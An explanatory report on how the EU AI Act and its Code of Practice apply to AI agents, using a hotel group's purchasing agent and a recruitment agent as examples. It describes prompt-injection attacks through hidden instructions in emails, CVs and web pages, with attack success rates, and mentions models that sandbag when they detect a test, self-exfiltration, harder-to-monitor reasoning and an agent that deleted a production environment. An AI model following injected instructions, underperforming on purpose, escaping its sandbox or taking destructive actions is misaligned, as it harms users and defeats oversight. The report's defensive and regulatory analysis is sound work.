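The signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk across its models. The framework sets out when during development the signatory will run quick interim tests. It also describes the risk levels the signatory uses, the safeguards it would need at each level, and when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. The signatory must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

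Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, using a list of examples that includes risks to economic security and privacy. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

The diverted invoice in Ghent fits none of the four named risks well. If thousands of companies ran agents with the same weakness, the developer could treat payment fraud as a further systemic risk. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and the developer could argue that a fraudster can trick weaker models just as easily. It could then drop payment fraud, one of the most ordinary dangers of agents, at the second step of the assessment.

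To analyse the risks, the signatory gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate need not be a number and can be as simple as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The testing rules are stricter, requiring results that are reproducible and informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions.

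For each of the four named risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risks are acceptable, and adds a safety margin for weak tests or safeguards that might fail. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

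The company must apply safeguards robust enough to withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaking (phrasing requests so that the model ignores its restrictions). The Code's examples include filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and releasing it in stages, but the Code lets the company choose which safeguards to use.

**Securing the model.** Anyone who steals the model's parameters can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, so the other safeguards depend on keeping the parameters secure. The signatory chooses which attackers it intends to withstand, but they must include insiders, which under the Code can include AI models, and outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If the model can run code, the signatory must use sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to reduce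 the risk that the model copies itself out. A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than one whose parameters are already public for download.

**The Model Report.** Finally, the signatory sends the AI Office a report on the individual model. In it, the signatory must justify why the risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain what it assumed about how others would build the model into their systems. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. For an agent, a sample can be the full record of its steps.

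### The passages on agents

The European Commission has identified the passages of the chapter that it considers relevant to autonomy and agents. Most of these passages list things to think about, and only the last sets a minimum for the tests.

| Passage | Subject | Effect on a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 5 | Ability to operate autonomously | Possible source of risk to consider |
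| Appendix 1.3.1, point 7 | Ability to plan, forecast or strategise over a long horizon | Possible source of risk to consider |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems | Possible source of risk to consider |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 4 | Level of human oversight | Possible source of risk to consider |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | Interactions with other AI models and systems | Possible source of risk to consider |
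| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents | Example of a safeguard it may choose |
| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Test set-up must match likely misuse and expected use | Minimum requirement for tests |

The two points in Appendix 1.3.1 concern what the model can do. To assess autonomy, a provider would look at how long the model keeps working without help and whether it recovers from its own mistakes. To assess planning, the provider would look at whether the model can pursue a plan across many steps, such as splitting a large fraudulent payment into small ones over several weeks. Neither point sets a limit on autonomy or planning.

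Appendix 1.3.3 covers the conditions under which the model works, which the Code calls affordances. Under point 1, the provider should consider which tools the model can use, including other AI systems, because a model with access to a power grid's controls poses different risks from the same model in a chat window. Point 4 covers the difference between an agent that needs a clerk to approve every payment and one that makes payments on its own. Point 12 covers interactions between agents, but the Code gives no method for testing those interactions.

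Measure 5.1, point 7 mentions specialised communication protocols, tools for monitoring incidents and ways to identify models. An identifier could let the bank's payment service detect that an agent, not a clerk, had sent an instruction. A signatory that offers none of these still complies if its other safeguards are appropriate.

The Commission's list gives only examples and leaves out some of the most relevant text. Point 13 of Appendix 1.3.1 covers the ability to use tools directly, including "computer use", in which the model operates software through a screen as a person would. Appendix 1.3.2 adds the tendency to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. Under the glossary, a model with access to different tools counts as a different version, so a provider can't simply assume that its findings for one version hold for the next.

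Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The provider must do this at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. The tests must also match the expected context of use, for example with equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its instructions). The provider must take into account the integrations it plans or is considering, as well as those in use for similar models if it knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

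### Why the tools belong in the test

A model without tools can only produce text, but one with tools can act, see the result and try again, which may greatly change what it can achieve. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the whole task in 0.95^20, or about 36%, of attempts. If a tool detects each failed step and lets the model retry it once, and failures are independent, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the same model completes the task in about 95% of attempts. A provider that tested the model only without this tool would badly underestimate what it can do.

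A model's capabilities are closely tied to its tools, as OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra shows. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. It says that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A test of Astra's answers to written questions about software security could have missed this ability.

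Tools also change how easily an outsider can turn the model against its user. The best public figures come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document published in February 2026 in which the developer, Anthropic, describes the model's tests and safeguards. In one group of tests in its chapter on agents, testers tried to misuse the model for harmful coding and computer use. In another, they hid instructions in material the model would read while working, as the fraudster did in the Ghent example.

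SuperAlign, a personal blog, reproduces some of the results of the second group:

| What the agent worked with | Extra safeguards | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tools in a terminal | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Coding tools in a terminal | On | 200 | 0% |
| A graphical screen | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| A graphical screen | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| A graphical screen | On | 200 | 57.1% |

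The same model resisted every attack in one setting but failed against most of them in another. A provider that tested only the coding agent could have concluded that it had solved the problem. If a provider had allowed each attacker only one attempt, it would have reported a 17.8% attack success rate for an agent that attackers can usually defeat with repeated attempts.

The weakness also seems to vary between scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. The rate after 200 tries was only 78.6%, so attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. An agent provider would want to know which kind of scenario its own product resembles, which an average doesn't show.

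Anthropic's defences include safety training, classifiers (small programs that screen content for attacks) and specialised monitors. The extra safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on the screen-based agent by about a quarter. Anthropic released the model, accepting that the rate was still 57.1% under persistent attack. This may have been reasonable, because real attackers do not always get 200 attempts and customers can add their own protections. However, a fraudster who sends invoices by email can make 200 attempts at almost no cost.

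Anthropic has released several models since the one these figures describe. For Claude Opus 5, it again tested malicious coding, computer use and prompt injection, and also tested whether the model would run influence operations by itself. A system card also differs from a Model Report because Anthropic decides what goes in the card, while the Code prescribes what the AI Office receives in the report.

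### What the developer can do about the risk

A developer that finds a serious risk has several options, and most large developers combine them.

The developer can restrict the model's tools. A model that cannot reach a payment service cannot pay a fraudster, even if the fraudster deceives it, and no other safeguard offers that certainty. But the developer controls only the tools it supplies. Even if it cuts its own code runner off from the internet, the Lisbon firm can still connect the model to a payment service with a few lines of code. If the developer has published the model's parameters, it has no control over the tools.

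Limiting access lets the developer keep a dangerous function available to people with a good use for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has a different level of safeguards. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first and then, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people working on defence. Limiting access suits cybersecurity well because defenders need much the same skills as attackers. It does less to protect an invoice agent, because all the agent's users are legitimate and attackers can reach it without an account.

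The developer can also train the model to ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible. Confirming a payment is a small inconvenience compared with the loss it may prevent, and confirmation helps even against attacks that nobody foresaw. But the agent provider, not the developer, decides whether a person sees the request, and some customers buy agents so that nobody has to answer such requests.

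Monitoring can catch misuse that testers never imagined, and it leaves the model useful. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists it among the stronger restrictions on Astra, along with stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model. Monitoring works only as well as the developer can interpret the model's behavior. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found Astra substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 through its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. A developer in that position can still watch which tools the model calls, but may learn of a harmful plan only when the model begins to carry it out. The Code gives less legible reasoning as an example of what belongs in the Model Report, because such information helps the AI Office judge whether safeguards work.

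Delaying release gives the developer time to look for undiscovered weaknesses before customers are exposed to them. It is probably also the most expensive option for the developer, particularly if competitors go ahead. Delay does not remove the risk inside the company, where staff may be running the model with tools every day. The Code's rule on acceptable risk therefore covers development and use as well as sale.

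For a model as capable as Astra at breaking into systems, limited access combined with monitoring seems the most defensible choice, provided the developer can enforce the limits. For the purchasing agent, restricting payments to known accounts would help far more, but the Californian developer is poorly placed to do that.

### How the assessment goes wrong

A developer can follow every step and still test its model under conditions that don't match how customers use it. Suppose the Californian company tests its model in half-hour sessions with a browser and a code runner, while the Lisbon firm's agent runs for weeks, remembers earlier invoices and has access to a bank account. Appendix 3.2 requires the developer to match that set-up if it plans or is considering such an integration, or if it knows that people already use similar models in this way. A developer that never asks its customers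 what they build might claim not to have known. The Code's recitals mention cooperation with companies that build on the model, but they don't specify how much a provider must find out.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The Code expects signatories to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). More realistic test environments also help here, since a model has less reason to suspect a test if the mailbox and invoices look genuine. Even a careful developer may need to replace its tests. OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card 19 days after release, explaining that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

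The developer also sets its own risk limits. Its tiers must be measurable, and it must justify them to the AI Office, but the Code contains no common figure for how well a model may perform at, for example, breaking into networks before the risk becomes unacceptable. A company whose model reaches its highest tier can add a higher one, as long as it updates its framework and records why. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, judged that Astra had met it, and chose the protections it considered enough to make release acceptable. OpenAI applied its strictest label to its own product, so self-made limits clearly have some value, but they depend on the company being willing to apply them when a delay would be expensive.

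The AI Office has little opportunity to object before a model is released. A signatory must give it the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but can do so the same day, and nothing in the chapter requires the company to wait for approval. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim version in the meantime.

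Tools added after the assessment cause a further problem. Measure 7.6 gives "access to additional tools" as an example of a change that can require a new Model Report. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must complete the whole assessment and the updated report before offering the changed model on the market. This is one of the Code's most useful rules for agents, because it prevents a company from assessing a harmless chat model and then adding a browser the following month without reassessing it.

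The rule applies only if the change materially undermines the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it does. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. It described them as built on existing model and agent capabilities. That may be accurate, and the appendix does not show that OpenAI neglected any duty. But a company could use the same reasoning to argue that it needs no new assessment, even though people have fewer natural occasions to check an agent that never switches off. The Code includes human oversight in its list of risk sources, so in a case like this the provider should have to explain why the change is immaterial.

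If a customer adds the tool, the developer has more time. It must update the report within a reasonable period after it becomes aware of a material change in how people use the model. Until then, the report may not match the agent in use.

### How much the Code leaves to the provider

Gardhouse and Oueslati consider these model providers' duties regarding agents "vague" and want the AI Office to issue guidance. They ask what a provider must do to account for "foreseeable" integrations of its model into agents, and which safeguards against loss of control would be adequate for an agent. Appendix 3.2 of the Code partly answers the first question. On the second, the Code defines the risk and lists possible measures.

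Even organisations that want to follow the Code closely have to interpret it. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted a sample framework and marked which parts of the Code each passage came from. The Code calls for a "high-level description" of a company's processes, and METR took this to include an explanation of how the company will meet Commitments 2 to 6. A company that preferred a shorter document could read the phrase differently.

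Developers differ in what they publish, which gives some idea of how they use their discretion. VentureBeat compared disclosures on prompt injection and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but no success rates for different kinds of agent or for repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates. The AI Office may well have received more detail, but an agent provider choosing between these models could not compare them on prompt injection, the risk that matters most to it.

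There is a reasonable case for letting developers choose how to test their agents. Test methods change within months, so a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models to pass it. The chapter requires signatories to keep up with the state of the art, so the standard should rise as methods improve. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The experts who chaired the drafting say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website that the chapter specifies "a way" of complying with part of the Act, which leaves companies free to find others.

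Developers disagree about how heavy the burden is. Meta did not sign the Code, while xAI signed only this chapter, which suggests that at least one company with objections to the Code found the risk assessment acceptable.

The critics are most persuasive about acceptable risk. A developer knows better than a regulator which tests suit its model, but it has no special insight into how much danger the public should tolerate, and it has a financial interest in the answer. Common minimum tiers for the four named risks would limit the developer's discretion over acceptable risk without dictating the tests. For agents, a more modest step would achieve a good deal. The AI Office could require every Model Report to state which tools the developer tested, how long the agent ran and how many attempts an attacker had. The developer would still depend on its customers for some of this information, because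 the Code binds only the model providers that sign it and does not oblige the Lisbon firm to tell the Californian developer that it has connected the model to a bank.

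## Building an agent that people can supervise

The Californian developer must give the Lisbon firm information about its model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider of a general-purpose model must write and keep up to date documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. This duty applies whether or not the resulting agent is high-risk, so it covers the firm's purchasing agent.

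### What the model's developer must hand over

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents. The developer must describe:

- the tasks the model is for, the kinds of system it can go into and the acceptable use policy;
- how the model interacts with outside hardware or software, and what a builder needs in order to integrate it;
- the architecture, number of parameters, licence, release date and relevant software versions;
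- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer curated them.

In Annex XII, only the item on outside hardware and software comes close to covering an agent's tools, and a developer could probably satisfy it by explaining the format of the model's tool calls. The developer must keep its evaluation results ready for the AI Office and national authorities, but Annex XII doesn't require it to share them with the firm that will connect the model to a bank account.

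An agent builder would want to know several things that Annex XII does not require the model's developer to disclose. One is how often the model followed hidden instructions, with which tools and after how many attempts. The others are how the model behaves after several hours of work, whether it reports its own failed steps, and when the developer plans to replace it with a new version under the same name.

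The firm can still argue for some of it. The annex is only a minimum, and Article 53 separately requires documentation that explains the model's limitations. Claude Opus 4.6's vulnerability to persistent attackers when it uses a graphical screen is one such limitation. Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so a developer might claim that detailed attack results are confidential. It could still share a summary by type of tool, which would reveal little and which Anthropic already publishes.

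### Agreements with the companies behind the tools

For a high-risk agent, Article 25(4) also requires the firm to have a written agreement on information and technical access with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The firm would need these agreements if, for example, it sold a second product, an agent that reads job applications for hotels, looks up qualifications online, ranks the candidates and sends the rejections. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these contracts, according to the European Commission.

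The article doesn't list what the agreement must contain, but Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests what it could cover for several of the high-risk requirements. For risk management, a supplier could describe its product's purpose, the risks it has found and the tests it has run. For accuracy and cybersecurity, it could share average performance, the conditions that reduce it, and known vulnerabilities. Schnurr also wants suppliers to report changes without being asked, because customers can't ask about updates they don't know exist.

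These agreements are hard to apply to an agent that chooses its tools while it works. If the recruitment agent uses a search engine to check that a hotel school exists, the search company may never learn that a high-risk system used its service. The open-source exemption rarely helps, because free web services typically have no open-source licence.

Schnurr thinks a written agreement is not feasible for such calls. He would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the agent's provider covering the high-risk system. Each would collect what it needs from its own suppliers. A supplier could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms, unless its conduct showed that it had accepted such a use.

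His reading would make the article workable, and would also suit the technology companies that support the series in which his paper appeared. The Act's wording is stricter, since it covers tools that "are used or integrated" in a high-risk system. Until the AI Office or a court settles the point, the firm would be safest limiting the recruitment agent to a fixed list of tools from companies that have signed agreements. This makes the agent less flexible, which seems acceptable when it is ranking job applicants.

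A developer that publishes its model's parameters under a free licence owes no Annex XII documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. But the open-source exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models, so the article, read literally, requires that developer to sign an agreement with anyone who builds a high-risk agent on its model, even someone who downloaded it without the developer's knowledge. Schnurr's direct-contract test would remove most of these cases from the requirement.

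### High-risk requirements for an agent that chooses its own steps

The recruitment agent must meet the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027. These requirements are easiest to apply to a system that turns an input into an output, such as a program that scores a CV. An agent also decides the steps in between, and its provider must apply the requirements to those steps too.

Article 9 requires providers to continually find, assess and reduce known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. An agent that has 12 tools and takes five steps can make 248,832 (12^5) different sequences of tool calls, too many for anyone to review. The provider can start with harmful outcomes instead, such as a leaked medical certificate, and work out which tools and data could lead to each one.

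Removing tools makes the analysis much easier. With four tools, the same five steps allow only 1,024 sequences. The AAIF advises companies to give an agent only the credentials it needs and to require human approval before any action that could affect a person's rights, money or employment.

Under Article 12, the system must record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that the provider and the deployer can spot risks and substantial modifications. For an agent, a record of the final ranking is not enough. The AAIF recommends recording both what the agent requested and what happened, which can differ, for instance when the agent reports that it sent an invitation but the mail server rejected it. It also recommends recording which versions of the model and the company's policy were in use at the time.

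The provider should probably also record what the agent read just before it acted, although this means storing more of the applicants' personal data. Schnurr points out that a provider typically has no access to the logs of a service that its system calls over the internet. The firm would need to negotiate that access in its written agreements.

Article 13 requires instructions that enable the deployer to understand and use the system properly. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions must also state the system's accuracy levels and how the provider measured them. For an agent, useful instructions would name the tools the provider tested, the actions the agent can take without asking, and the added connections that would make the test results unreliable. A provider that promises only that its agent "handles recruitment" has to account for a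 much wider range of behaviour.

Article 14's human oversight requirement raises the most difficult design questions. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state" (wording from activeMind.legal's reproduction of the Act). The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

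The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for this as asymmetrically divided between providers and deployers.

Gardhouse and Oueslati doubt that stopping an agent is as simple as Article 14 suggests, because an agent may act faster than people can follow or do things they cannot undo. They cite Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which they say deleted a production environment in December 2025 and triggered a 13-hour outage. A stop button would not have helped once the deletion was complete. They also object that Article 14 relies mainly on human attention for oversight, when agents need technical aids such as anomaly detection.

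The second objection is only partly convincing. The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets people detect and address anomalies. If the agent acts quickly, the provider could hardly do this without software that flags unusual steps.

The objection about irreversible actions is stronger, but the provider can partly address it through design. The recruitment agent could hold its rejections in an outbox for 24 hours. If someone stops the agent during that time, no applicant has yet received a wrong decision, which is a reasonable version of a safe state.

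Asking a person to approve every step would be impractical. If the agent takes 40 steps for each of 300 applicants and a person spends ten seconds on each step, the checks take more than 33 hours. A person who reviews only the 300 final decisions can spend two minutes on each and finish in ten hours. That is still a lot of work, but two minutes gives the reviewer time to read the application.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is hard to define when a task has no single correct answer. Gardhouse and Oueslati give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, equity and fraud prevention. Ranking receptionists presents the same problem. The provider can measure whether the agent reads certificates correctly and applies the hotel's criteria consistently. A hotel would learn more from those figures than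 from a single score for ranking quality.

Robustness is how well a system copes with errors and unexpected conditions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model may perform as expected on familiar test data and still fail when its inputs change. An agent partly creates its own inputs, because each step affects what it sees next. If a hiring agent misreads a job title early on, it may search for the wrong qualification and reject an applicant for lacking it.

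Gardhouse and Oueslati think the Act approaches robustness too narrowly, through technical redundancy such as backup systems. They worry more about an agent's objectives shifting gradually and about faults that emerge only after long use. A provider would have to run its agent for weeks in realistic conditions to find these problems.

### The missing standards

Harmonised standards should eventually explain how to meet these requirements. As of October 2026, no harmonised standard covered Articles 9 or 12 to 15, so none explained how those articles apply to agents.

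In May 2026 Gardhouse and Oueslati were still urging the Commission to make sure the standards committee addressed agents explicitly, starting with human oversight, the personal data that agents collect as they work, and accuracy in open-ended tasks. This order seems right for the recruitment agent, because its provider must decide now where a person can step in. If the final standards don't cover agents, a provider could follow them exactly and claim the presumption of conformity for an agent that nobody can supervise properly.

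### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Article 50 already applies to the purchasing agent and requires its provider to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved on 20 July, explain how this duty applies to agents. Releasing an agent under an open-source licence does not exempt the provider.

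The guidelines cover agents that can interact with the person instructing them or with other people while carrying out a task, such as making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating contracts or buying things. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the purchasing agent emails the linen supplier about a missing order number, the message should carry an AI label and name the hotel group.

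The provider often cannot predict whether a person will read what its agent sends. In that case the agent's basic design must make it identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Applied to the purchasing agent, the guidelines lead to these results:

| Situation | Is disclosure necessary? |
|---|---|
| The agent emails a supplier's clerk | Yes, by the first message |
| It writes to a shared mailbox that staff probably read | Yes |
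| It exchanges data with a freight company's agent, and no person sees the messages | No |
| It drafts an email, which a hotel clerk properly reviews and sends | No |
| A clerk could review the email, but the agent sends it unreviewed | Yes |
| A supplier asks whether it is a machine | Yes, even if it has already said so |

One prominent notice before the first exchange with each person will usually suffice. A notice in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or a signature that says only "assistant" is not enough. The provider must ensure that the notice works for as long as the system is in use, whoever deploys it. Article 50(1) does not place the same duty on the hotel group, so the Lisbon firm should not provide an easy way to switch the notice off.

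The European Commission limits the exception for obvious AI use to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt left". People may know that agents exist without recognising one in an email, so the linen supplier's clerk should get the notice.

The hotel group's own staff may not need to be told that the agent is AI, because the guidelines treat this as obvious to trained employees who know that their internal procurement assistant uses AI. Elsewhere, though, the guidelines state that an agent should identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps such as authorisation and reporting. They don't explain how to reconcile these two passages.

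The email to the supplier also needs a machine-readable mark under Article 50(2) because a person will read it, but the agent's web requests and intermediate reasoning do not need one. The guidelines exempt some business applications, but only for strictly technical output that stays inside the organisations concerned, so emails to suppliers are not exempt.

The EU's AI transparency guidelines devote a long paragraph to agents and explain elsewhere which agent outputs need marking. They also name key steps for disclosure and cover several agents working together. The law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* calls the guidelines' reading of Article 50(1) "decisively agentic". Nair (2026), in *The EU Published Three Transparency Documents in Six Weeks*, claims that the guidelines and two related documents never mention agents, which is wrong about the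 guidelines. Nair's argument that builders get no guidance on where to disclose an agent's involvement in a long chain of actions is also too strong.

A stronger criticism is that the Commission's guidelines go further than Article 50(1), which requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission adds a duty to name the person behind the agent, on the grounds that people should know who delegated authority and who is accountable. This is sensible, but the guidelines are not binding, so a provider could challenge the added duty in court.

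The guidelines also do little to ensure that the disclosure is true. A fraudster's agent can claim to represent the linen supplier as easily as the supplier's own agent can. The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity through the EU's digital identity wallets, but it asks for verifiable disclosure only "to the extent feasible".

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Disclosure would not have prevented the loss in Ghent, where the fraudster attacked the agent through an email. The same method works through a web page. A language model receives its provider's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page as one stream. Developers train models to follow the provider and the user, but nothing reliably stops text on the page from affecting what the model does next.

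Prompt injection exploits this weakness, often with text that a human reader won't notice. When the user asks for something harmless that involves reading this text, the agent may treat it as part of its task and carry it out with the user's permissions. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an incident in which an agent followed such instructions on a web page, stole its user's login credentials and sent them to an external server.

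This kind of attack depends on the agent reading untrusted text, having access to something valuable and being able to send or spend it. Blocking any of these can prevent the loss, and each company can do part of the work:

| Company | Safeguards it can provide | Main limitation | Duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training against hidden instructions; filters for suspicious text; attack figures for each type of tool | It cannot know whether a supplier has really changed banks | Documentation for builders; mitigation only of systemic risks |
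| Agent provider | Separating the part that reads from the part that pays; fixed rules on recipients; approval for unusual actions | Strict rules make the agent less useful | Articles 9 and 15, if the agent is high-risk |
| Tool operator | Spending limits; delays for new recipients; separate credentials for agents | It sees the request but not the email that prompted it | Information and assistance under Article 25(4), if the agent is high-risk |

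The agent provider should carry the main responsibility, because it chooses the tools and knows what the agent is for. It can also write rules in ordinary program code, which a cleverly worded email cannot change. The Lisbon firm could make the payment program reject any account that isn't on an approved list, and keep the agent from editing the list. A person would then have to confirm a supplier's new bank details by calling the phone number already on file.

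As a rough calculation, suppose attackers fool the model in 57.1% of cases, the rate for persistent attacks in Anthropic's screen-based tests with safeguards on, and the account rule stops 19 out of 20 of the resulting payments. The attackers would then succeed in about 3% of cases. The rule would help less against an attack that doesn't need a new account, such as an instruction to pay a genuine supplier twice.

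Many agents need to act on what they read. An agent that books travel, for example, can't ignore a web page that says the hotel is full. No fixed rule can identify every harmful instruction in such material, so the builder still depends on the model provider to supply a model that resists these instructions and to report honestly how often it fails.

Tool operators can limit or stop an agent when other safeguards fail. A bank that issues separate credentials for the agent can give it a lower spending limit than the hotel's clerk has and block it without locking the clerk out. The bank can do this only if the Lisbon firm or the hotel group tells it that an agent is making the payments. If they let the agent use the clerk's login, the bank cannot tell the two apart.

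The Act's cybersecurity requirements will apply to the recruitment agent, where the threat might be a CV with a hidden line telling the agent to put that applicant first. Article 15 doesn't name this kind of attack, as Gardhouse and Oueslati point out, but its text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes the CV fairly well.

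The model's task was to rank applicants by the hotel's criteria, and it failed to do so. A provider could argue that the model made no mistake because it understood the line and followed it, but that argument is weak. Even if a court accepted it, Article 9 would still require the provider to deal with foreseeable misuse, and a job applicant has an obvious motive for trying to influence the ranking.

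## Running an agent inside an organisation

Once the hotel group in Ghent has bought its purchasing agent, the group's decisions largely determine how much damage the agent could do. The group connects the mailbox, provides a bank login and decides whether a clerk sees a payment before it goes out. The AI Act currently has few rules on these decisions. Its detailed duties for deployers, in Articles 26 and 27, cover only high-risk systems and start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Until then, and probably permanently for the purchasing agent, a deployer's duties come from a few general provisions, other laws and its contract with the supplier.

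### What binds a deployer today

Several prohibitions in Article 5 cover the use of a system as well as its sale, so a deployer can breach them on its own. An agent that joined staff video calls and identified angry people by their voices would breach the ban on emotion recognition at work, unless it served a medical or safety purpose. The ban on exploiting people's age or disability covers a system's effect as well as its objective. A hotel group whose sales agent pushed confused elderly guests into ruinous bookings might therefore have a weak defence in showing that it did not intend this. The new ban on intimate imagery, which applies from 2 December 2026, is narrower for deployers and covers only those who use a system for the purpose of making such material.

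The deployer's transparency duties barely affect the purchasing agent. Under Article 50, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers must disclose deep fakes and tell people when they expose them to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. If an agent wrote and posted a notice about legionella in one of the hotel group's hotels without human review, the notice would need a label.

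The AI literacy duty does apply to the purchasing agent. Article 4, as worded in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers staff and anyone else who operates AI on the company's behalf, so the group must include the temporary workers in its accounts office. It must consider what these people already know and where they use the system. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary one, so the group has to make a real effort. A sensible start would be an hour in which the clerks look at an invoice with a hidden instruction, learn which payments need their approval and practise switching the agent off.

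Other EU laws may also apply, depending on who uses the agent. According to the law firm Steptoe, organisations in essential or important sectors may have to include agents in their cybersecurity risk management under the NIS2 Directive. Financial firms have duties on operational resilience and outside suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, and consumer law may apply to an agent that deals with hotel guests. A separate Digital Omnibus would amend NIS2 and data protection law, but Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that disagreement over its content had delayed a vote planned for 29 June.

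For the hotel group, the contract with the Lisbon firm may matter more than most of these laws. It can give the group rights that the Act does not give the user of an ordinary agent, such as notice before the firm replaces the model, a copy of the logs and a spending limit that works. The contract can also add duties, such as having a clerk approve payments above €5,000. If the group switches that step off, the firm will cite this after a loss.

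### Data protection duties that agents strain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the purchasing agent because its mailbox contains the names of suppliers' clerks and the bank details of sole traders. Nannini and colleagues list vendor and employee data as a trigger for the GDPR in their entry on finance agents, whose tasks include checking invoices against orders and initiating payment.

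Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has published the most detailed guidance so far, the 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The document lists measures that companies could take when agents handle personal data. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls the AEPD the first European data protection authority to issue such elaborate guidance on the subject. The UK's ICO published a shorter commentary a month earlier, in January 2026.

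**Controller and processor.** Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The AEPD treats an agent as a technical means of processing. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the organisation that deploys the agent and determines the purposes and essential means of the processing remains responsible for it, even though the agent carries it out. The hotel group is therefore the controller for its invoice mailbox, even when nobody there knows which emails the agent opened. The Lisbon firm is probably a processor. If it reused the emails to improve its own product, it would become a controller for that use because the purpose would be its own.

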